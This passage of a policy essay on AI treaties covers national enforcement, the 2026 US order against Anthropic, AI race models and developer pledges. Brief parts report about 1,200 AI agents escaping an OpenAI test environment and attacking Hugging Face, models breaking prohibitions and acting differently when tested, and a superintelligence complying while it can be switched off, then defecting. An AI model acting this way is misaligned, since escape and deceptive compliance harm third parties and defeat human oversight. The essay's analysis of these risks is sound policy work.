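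Allowing foreign inspectors into American data centres would be a major political concession, but continuous government inspection of private business is common. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site. Congress has also changed domestic law to carry out treaties, as when it amended the Clean Air Act to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

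### The 2026 order to Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a host state can make a frontier developer withdraw a product. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) is timestamped 10:36 that evening, so the shutdown took at most about five and a quarter hours.

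The department did not publish the order, but a reporter saw a copy. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited export-control laws but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. It thought the weakness was minor and called the order a misunderstanding, but obeyed.

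The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. It ended the directive altogether on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

This is good evidence that a host state can control what a frontier company sells, even when the company disagrees. It is weaker evidence about training, because the order did not stop Anthropic from developing new models, and its other models stayed online. A government that had promised other states to limit AI would have powerful tools for keeping that promise, but the episode cannot show that it would want to use them, because the United States was not carrying out a treaty.

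The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as technology subject to export control. Since 2009 it had issued three opinions that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may have lacked that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A company that challenged the order might have won, but probably not before the models had been offline for some time.

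Critics also objected to how the government used its power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) raises the concern that private, one-off orders leave industry and the public unsure what the threat is. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and some people suspected that officials had singled it out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, it wanted a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in a statute and based on technical facts. A law passed to implement a treaty could provide that process, and other countries would have more reason to trust it than an order that one minister could issue and then withdraw 18 days later.

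### Where national enforcement can fail

States often promise to pass laws but take years to do it. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and in 2003 its members had to agree on a plan to get more of them to comply with Article VII. Even supportive governments were slow. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing statute until October 1998, and India ratified in 1996 but did not pass its own until 2000. An AI agreement that gave parties 120 days to register and gather their chips would need those laws much sooner. Negotiators could require each state to pass its laws before joining, though this would delay the start of the agreement. MIRI suggests starting with smaller steps, such as tracking chips at home and giving notice of large training runs, which would let governments build the necessary agencies first.

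American courts could be another obstacle. A limit on training runs resembles ordinary industrial regulation, but a ban on research raises questions of free speech. Scher and colleagues rely partly on the precedent of nuclear secrecy, under which some information is restricted as soon as anyone creates it, even a private citizen. They acknowledge that the constitutionality of this is unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. If judges struck down the research limits, the United States would still owe the duty to other parties but could no longer enforce the limits at home.

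Regulators may be too weak, or too close to the companies they oversee. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing superintelligence that Miotti later wrote with colleagues, relies on national regulators that are sufficiently independent of politicians. China's regulators lack that independence. They answer to the Communist Party and often enforce rules in bursts that follow its current priorities. Local officials also have reasons to be lenient, because a successful AI lab brings growth and prestige, which help their careers.

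Something similar happened when China tried to clean up its air between 2013 and 2017. Some officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local industry, until Beijing sent its own inspectors. With AI, a city government might delay inspecting a lab it favours, or help the lab write a reassuring safety report. The national regulator would then send false information to the other parties to the treaty, perhaps without knowing it.

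An AI treaty may not need to demand independent regulators, however. China's nuclear regulators also sit within the Party-led state, yet most accounts of the country's civil nuclear safety are favourable. The regulators have technical expertise, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out some inspections in the country. An AI treaty could likewise require competent staff and access for foreign inspectors, without requiring China to change its political system. The air-pollution campaign also suggests that Beijing can overrule a province when it cares enough. A decision in Beijing to let a lab cheat would be a harder problem, because no domestic regulator could be expected to prevent it.

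American regulators also have weaknesses. According to S&P Global, members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, whether his staff had done their own analysis before the order to Anthropic. He said that other parts of the Commerce Department did this kind of assessment. An agency that had to approve hundreds of training runs would need many more people who could read the code, and most people with that skill now work for the companies it would regulate.

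Companies will also lobby, usually for looser rules. The exceptions in the MIRI draft would be an obvious target, since a developer has a strong incentive to describe a general-purpose model as medical research. Companies may also try to get the rules used against their competitors. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House about Anthropic's safeguards before the June order. Amazon has invested in Anthropic but also develops its own models. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, and told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

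A treaty would make some of this lobbying harder. A company that wanted a higher compute limit would have to persuade both Washington and Beijing, because under the MIRI draft either could veto the change. But lobbyists could still ask Congress to cut the regulator's budget or override the treaty. In American law a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty, though the United States would still be in breach of its obligations to the other parties.

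Finally, a company might move to a country that had not joined the treaty, but moving its registered office would achieve little while its staff and data centres stayed behind. A treaty can also cover people who go abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires parties to apply their criminal law to their own citizens anywhere in the world, so an American engineer who made nerve gas in a non-party state would still be breaking US law, although the United States might have trouble arresting them. The MIRI draft requires parties to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from funding, hosting, supervising or teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. If all three countries were parties, each would have to stop its part of the work.

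It would be harder to stop a company from rebuilding abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff between them, and a much smaller group may be essential. A few dozen of those people could leave legally before a treaty took effect, give up their citizenship and take jobs in a state outside the treaty. They would still need chips, which the parties could refuse to export, but an export ban would not stop every shipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken at least 100,000 H100s into China despite American export controls.

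## How a treaty could influence developers it does not govern

Licences and inspections do little about a company that has moved to a non-party state, or whose own government doesn't want to restrain it. A treaty could still affect such a company indirectly. If the treaty made governments feel less threatened by one another, they might stop urging their companies to hurry, and the companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation. Such a treaty wouldn't need to mention training runs, or even AI companies.

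Draper gave the clearest statement of this idea in 2020 and revised it with Elias Carayannis in 2022. His Universal Global Peace Treaty is mainly about war. He feared that a state might use a superintelligence to dominate the world, that a frightened rival might strike first to prevent this, or that the superintelligence might start a war for its own purposes. Although the treaty couldn't deal with non-state actors, he thought it could influence the states developing superintelligence, and perhaps the superintelligence itself.

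### A peace treaty with optional parts

The main body of the 2020 treaty is largely symbolic. Each party commits itself to universal peace, and falling numbers of deaths in armed conflict would measure progress. The more specific promises are in five optional protocols, and a state must accept at least one of them to join:

1. not to wage nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber war, including war enhanced by superintelligence;
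2. not to wage conventional war against another state;
3. not to declare that a state of war exists;
4. to negotiate an end to existing international conflicts;
5. to negotiate an end to existing civil wars.

Draper made the terms flexible to attract as many states as possible, but a state could therefore join by promising only to negotiate an end to its civil wars. The treaty would enter into force once 40 UN members had ratified it, the same number the 1997 landmine treaty required. The landmine treaty has influenced even some states that never joined it. The UN could respond to violations of the first two protocols with sanctions and then with force, though the United States and China could each veto such action in the Security Council.

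In the 2022 version, Draper and Carayannis put the ban on interstate war into the main text and kept one optional protocol, on civil wars. They also proposed a separate Cyberweapons and Artificial Intelligence Convention, whose parties would promise never to develop AGI or superintelligence as a weapon. This convention would come closer to regulating development, but a company building a superintelligence to sell as an office assistant could say it wasn't making a weapon.

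### Why governments might join

Draper explains why states would accept such a treaty by "conforming instrumentalism", a mixture of self-interest and concern for their standing among other states. The idea comes from *Conforming Instrumentalists* (Mantilla, 2017), which used government archives to examine how the United States and the United Kingdom decided to join the 1949 Geneva Conventions on protecting the wounded, prisoners and civilians in wartime. Mantilla found that both motives influenced the decisions to sign and ratify.

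According to Draper's account of the study, American officials wanted to ratify before the Soviet Union, to deny it a propaganda victory, but failed to do so. They also thought that "the court of public opinion" might lead the United States to keep to the rules even if an enemy broke them. British officials thought that a civilised state should take the lead. Draper infers that governments would compete for credit for supporting a peace treaty, and that Cold War-style rivalry might even help. He admits that a single rogue actor could defeat the treaty, another case of the unilateralist's curse, but expects the violator to face worldwide condemnation and resistance.

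Mantilla's evidence about motives is good because it comes from internal papers, where officials are often franker than in speeches. But he studied two Western democracies, and their reasons in 1949 tell us little about how China's leaders would treat an AI agreement today. He also explains why states joined, which is a separate question from whether they obeyed. *Regulating Conflict*, a study of why states ratified the Geneva treaties, also separates these questions but notes that they are often closely connected in practice.

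The Geneva Conventions also required less of their parties than a limit on AI would, because they restricted how armies could fight but let every state keep its army. Draper reports that hard-headed calculations of national interest dominated where a provision was especially demanding, and few provisions could be more demanding than one that made a state give up a lead in AI.

Concern for reputation can also produce a weak treaty. In 1949 Britain and France, both colonial powers, at first opposed a rule on the treatment of people in civil wars. When they became isolated, they switched to supporting the rule but inserted ambiguous wording that later helped states avoid it. A government could likewise praise an AI treaty in public while its negotiators blurred the definition of superintelligence.

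This pressure does not fall directly on companies. OpenAI may care about its reputation with customers and employees, but it has no standing among states to lose.

### How rivalry reduces safety

A treaty might also make developers more careful by easing the rivalry between their governments. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an AI race could end with a rival overtaking the United States, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. Rendall and his colleagues don't think that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so such a programme could provoke the competition that the United States fears.

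*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race of this kind. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

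A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, every other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, whereas accepting defeat would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore accepts defeat as long as

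*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can take precautions up to that level without losing the race. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes the AI it would have built more dangerous, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

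The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* = 1, which means that abandoning all precautions helps as much as having the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Extra teams generally increase it, which favours a joint project like the one Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners on safety.

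In the model, knowledge of capabilities increases the risk compared with complete ignorance, because a leader that knows its rival is close cuts precautions to stay ahead. If a treaty halved the enmity between two teams, from 1 to 0.5, but also revealed their capabilities through inspections, the risk would fall only from 50% to 42%, when it could have fallen to zero. In practice, developers already know much about one another from published test results, so inspections might add little to this danger. Inspections could also let each side check the other's precautions and agree to maintain them, a benefit the model leaves out.

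### If states make peace but companies compete

The teams in the model could be countries or companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies it to companies, so *e* measures how much one company minds another's success. A treaty could greatly improve relations between the United States and China without making OpenAI and Anthropic less determined to beat each other.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity towards every other, though they noted that a more refined model could vary it. When capabilities are known, their reasoning extends easily to unequal enmities. The leader can be only as careful as its most threatening rival allows, so its safety is the smallest value of Δ/*e* among its rivals.

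Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company leads. Its American competitor is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8, which limits the leader's safety to 0.25. A Chinese competitor is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1, which alone would limit the leader's safety to 0.3. If a treaty halves the Chinese company's enmity, that limit rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the leader's safety stays at 0.25 because of the American competitor.

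If the Chinese company is instead 0.2 behind and the American one 0.4 behind, with the same enmities as before, the treaty doubles the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Peace between governments therefore makes the leader more careful only if its most pressing competitor is foreign and that competitor's attitude follows its government's.

Rivalry between states can also affect how they regulate companies. *Global, selective, or both?* describes a "race to the bottom" in which countries neglect AI safety in the hope that local companies will thrive, and argues that international cooperation can prevent it. Companies have reason to encourage fear of foreign competition. Rendall and colleagues report that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". If a treaty eased that fear, Congress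 might be more willing to impose safety rules on every American developer at once, which would also stop them from undercutting one another.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played a simple game in pairs. In each round, a player could choose safe development and move one step forward, or unsafe development and move one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately, but increased the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

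The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. They found no significant difference in safety between the 60% and 90% groups, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The opponent's last move had more influence on those choices. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by more than 80%. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

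If governments and companies behave similarly, a treaty that made one side more careful might make the other more careful too. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. They also kept the competitive structure the same throughout, so they did not test what happens when rivalry falls. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players could also see each other's last move, while states would need inspections or intelligence to get similar information.

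### Would an AI respect a treaty?

Draper hoped that a superintelligence would notice his treaty, see from it that peace was among humanity's shared principles, ask why states had signed, and consider its own standing in their community. If politicians then ordered it to start a war, it might conclude that they were subverting its ethical principles, and hold back. Draper suggested that researchers study whether to let a young superintelligence sign the treaty as a gesture of goodwill. He thought even a 10% difference in how viciously such a war was fought would justify the effort, and that the treaty might sway a superintelligence against a war for global domination.

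An AI has no reason to care about a treaty unless its goals give it one. Draper himself summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's grounds for doubt, which are that a system can be extremely intelligent without sharing human values, and that even one with a harmless final goal may treat people as obstacles. Governments care about their reputations partly because they need trade and allies, and because other governments can punish them. A superintelligence able to defeat every government would not have these reasons. A weaker system might keep the treaty while people could still switch it off, then break it later, so its early compliance would prove little.

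Draper and Carayannis write in their 2022 abstract that the strategy could influence a superintelligence "particularly if it values conforming instrumentalism and peace". That condition is very demanding, because engineers who could reliably make a superintelligence value peace would already have solved much of the problem the treaty is meant to address.

A more practical proposal is to build compliance into the AI. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, considers doing this with AI agents, which are systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. A treaty-following agent would obey its user except when following an instruction would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, it would find and interpret the provisions that might apply. If the text was unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the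 likelihood of a breach and refuse to act if this exceeded the legal risk that the parties had agreed to accept.

Suppose two states promise not to use AI agents to attack each other's power grids. If an officer tells an agent to test the defences of a foreign electricity company, the agent has to decide whether this counts as an attack. An agent loyal only to its government might run the test, and the government could deny having ordered it. Other states would struggle to tell an unauthorised act from a deliberate one, so they would find even an honest government's promises harder to believe. Agents that follow treaties could make those promises more credible and reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but each side would still have to check that the other was using them.

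AI systems can already do some of the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue a fictional international case, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. But an agent that understands a rule may still break it. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that models have violated clear prohibitions that conflicted with their main goals, and that some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A model's written reasoning may not reveal how it reached a decision. In experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, models correctly described the method for identifying customary international law, then relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profit organisations.

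The article focuses on agents that states deploy and leaves out those of private actors. Among other limits, it suggests that a treaty could forbid government agents from carrying out uncontrollably fast AI research. A company's agents could continue the same research unless national law extended the rule to them.

### Draper's assumption about who leads

Draper expected states to control superintelligence by the time it mattered. He recognised that a company's developers might build the first one, but thought a state, political party or ideology would "very likely" take them over for national defence. In *The challenge of advanced cyberwar and the place of cyberpeace*, Carayannis and Draper (2023) still considered political subversion of a superintelligence by states "likely inevitable". When Draper discussed how his protocols might gradually deal with non-state actors, he was writing about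 armed groups in civil wars, and he wrote much less about a company that remained independent.

As of December 2026, companies still lead the development of AI. The US government was able to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but it does not own the company or run its research. If governments take over the leading projects, a treaty that reduces their rivalry would influence the people who decide how much safety to give up. Otherwise, every party could comply fully with Draper's peace treaty while a company on its territory built a superintelligence that nobody could control. The treaty would not oblige any government to stop the company, and the company would still have competitors at home.

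## The case for binding the developers directly

Companies still decide how quickly to train their next models, so some people want agreements that name the companies. A company cannot become a party to an ordinary treaty, but it can make a public pledge, as 16 companies did in Seoul in 2024, or a pact with its competitors. It can also sign a contract that lets in outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Or it can deposit a signed commitment with an independent body that monitors compliance, as some rebel groups have done to give up landmines.

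| Form | Who receives the promise | What can happen if the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The public or a government | Criticism, and perhaps lost staff or customers |
| Pact between companies | Competitors | Competitors stop complying too |
| Contract with evaluators | The evaluators | They report the problem, as far as the contract allows |
| Deposited commitment | An independent monitor | The monitor publishes its findings |

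None of these makes a company answerable to foreign governments in the way a treaty makes a state answerable to them. They could still supplement a treaty, or partly substitute for one while states have not agreed on one.

### How rebel groups gave up landmines

Only states can join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but rebel groups lay many of the mines. Since 2000 Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has asked such groups to sign a Deed of Commitment that accepts the ban. A group's leaders sign it together with Geneva Call and the government of the Canton of Geneva, which keeps the document. The group promises never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, including homemade ones that a victim sets off. It must also cooperate in clearing mines, order its fighters to comply and punish those who disobey. Signing does not change a group's legal status,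 which should reassure governments that object to anything resembling recognition.

Each group reports on its own conduct, and Geneva Call compares these reports with information from local organisations and the press. Geneva Call can also send inspectors, and the deed obliges the group to cooperate with them. If a group violates the deed, Geneva Call can say so publicly, but it cannot fine anyone or take them to court.

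More than 50 groups have signed, and according to Geneva Call, most have kept to the ban. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and had destroyed more than 20,000 mines by 2019, although its opponent, Morocco, has never joined the treaty. In Sudan, the main southern rebel movement signed in 2001. That may have made it easier for the government to ratify the treaty in 2003, since its enemy had already given up mines.

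This record probably makes the deed look more effective than it is. Groups that rely heavily on mines are the least likely to sign, and Islamic State, which laid them on a huge scale, never did. More than a dozen of the signatories were Somali factions, many of which later broke up. Inspectors also need access to war zones, and without it they may not be able to tell who laid a mine. When a mine killed Turkish soldiers in 2009, the army blamed the Kurdish PKK, a signatory, but Turkish prosecutors later charged one of the army's own generals.

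An AI company could make a similar deed, promising to stay below a limit on training and to admit monitors. The deed could apply to a company in a non-party state, whose government had no treaty duty to restrain it. But companies have less reason to sign than rebel leaders, who gain a respectability they rarely get otherwise. OpenAI is already a lawful business whose executives meet presidents. A frontier developer would also give up far more by limiting its training than an armed group does by giving up old mines. So far the leading companies have preferred pledges and contracts.

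### What the companies have promised

The Seoul pledge was the most ambitious of its time. At a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not bring the risks below that level, but the companies chose their own levels.

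In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. OpenAI revised its framework that April to say it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without detailed safety information. Google said it was honoring the commitments, and no one had the authority to settle the dispute. The commitments led several companies to write down rules that outsiders could judge them by, but the companies could still change those rules.

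Rivals could also cooperate directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. This gave each company an outside check, but only on models it had already released.

Far more serious cooperation came up for discussion after an accident in July 2026. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes how about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

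Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. He wrote that this meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to confirm it, not halting training. Amodei committed Anthropic to only the first of his three steps, giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The second step, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, needed other companies and some government help, and the third needed foreign governments.

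The other leaders' replies were much shorter. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit "independent evaluators with employee-like access". The day before, he had said that OpenAI was considering a slowdown, preferably together with the rest of the industry. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but said that the "details need working through". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Two companies had promised to admit evaluators, but none had promised to slow down by a stated amount.

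On 29 September six companies signed a broader pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it added no legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it set up no common auditor or single testing method. The companies could therefore all comply even if their auditors measured different things.

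Some companies slowed down, but they acted separately. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic could postpone it again if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

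### Evaluators inside the companies

A promise to slow down is hard to trust if outsiders can't check it. In September Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a firm that studies AI risks, complained that the public had to rely on developers to investigate their own accidents and report them honestly. "And from recent incidents, we've seen that they are doing neither," he said in WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Apollo became one of OpenAI's assessors two months later.

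Anthropic was the first developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's comparison with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks.

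Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, accidents and practices. It can demand that METR remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need approval to publish. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, partly because they feared losing trade secrets.

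OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. They cover four organisations, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own task. Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company, and whether its monitors would notice. METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

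OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is embarrassing. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

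In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that none of them covers an embedded evaluator's main job, checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal chat and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

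These contracts improve on the Seoul commitments because outsiders can now see some evidence that companies used to keep to themselves. But each company chose its evaluators and negotiated what they could see, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. If a treaty required its parties to put evaluators in every frontier company, with the same access and the same right to publish, companies could no longer seek out easier terms. Governments might, however, want to keep some findings secret for national security reasons, so the public could end up learning less.

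### What a treaty could repair

A company can withdraw a voluntary pledge at any time without being fined. It may face some legal risk if it lies about its practices, particularly to investors, but it can avoid most of that risk by announcing its withdrawal. A treaty could fix much of this weakness by requiring governments to turn the pledge into law. A company that no longer wanted to comply would then have to stop its work, move abroad or break the law. Its government could still leave the treaty, but that decision would be public and probably slower.

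Investors are another source of pressure. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and a listed company will find it harder to explain why it let a rival get ahead. Anthropic still announced its delay later that month, but *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

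A treaty that imposed the same delay on every leading company would leave their ranking unchanged, and investors would have less reason to punish any one of them. But the delay would still postpone every company's income, so shareholders in each would have a reason to lobby against the treaty.

#### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to slow down together may also be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that none of them would start a large training run before March. They might prevent a rushed and dangerous model, but they would also be competing less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions, such as the one for joint research, offer only partial protection.

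AI companies face much less antitrust risk when they discuss safety than when they agree on the pace of development. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which American antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The same reasoning would probably let one AI company warn another about a way around its safeguards, but it does not settle whether they may agree on when to train or release a model.

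The companies have been inconsistent about what they want. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Altman likewise said OpenAI need not wait for an exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

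Officials were mostly unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier company with a specific concern. The department can also review a planned collaboration in advance and say whether it would object, but a private party could still sue.

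A treaty could largely solve this antitrust problem, and there is a precedent. In 1974 a group of oil-importing countries agreed to share oil in an emergency, which required oil companies to exchange information and redirect supplies. Congress then gave the companies a limited antitrust defence for carrying out the agreement under government supervision. An AI treaty could work the same way, and could also oblige other parties to adjust their competition laws. Alternatively, a government could order every company to wait. Antitrust law would then hardly matter, because the companies would not need to agree among themselves. But Congress could do either without a treaty, so antitrust law is a better argument for legislation than for an international agreement.

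#### Developers who never join

A treaty would add most where a foreign rival refuses to make any promise. All six companies that signed the White House Accord are American. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek did not. Amodei fears that China could come to dominate the world if American companies held back a great deal in the belief that China was doing the same, and China then broke its word. A pact between American companies cannot remove that fear, but a treaty with China could if Beijing enforced the same limit on its own companies and the United States could check that it had.

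ABC News reports that Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expects joint testing of models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself to be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. The companies' promises could help, because a government may find it easier to accept an international limit that its own developers already observe.

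A treaty would have less effect on a developer in a non-party state, and very little on one that nobody has found. The developer in a non-party state might agree to sign a Geneva Call-style deed, but neither instrument would bind people determined to stay outside both.

### Speed and self-interest

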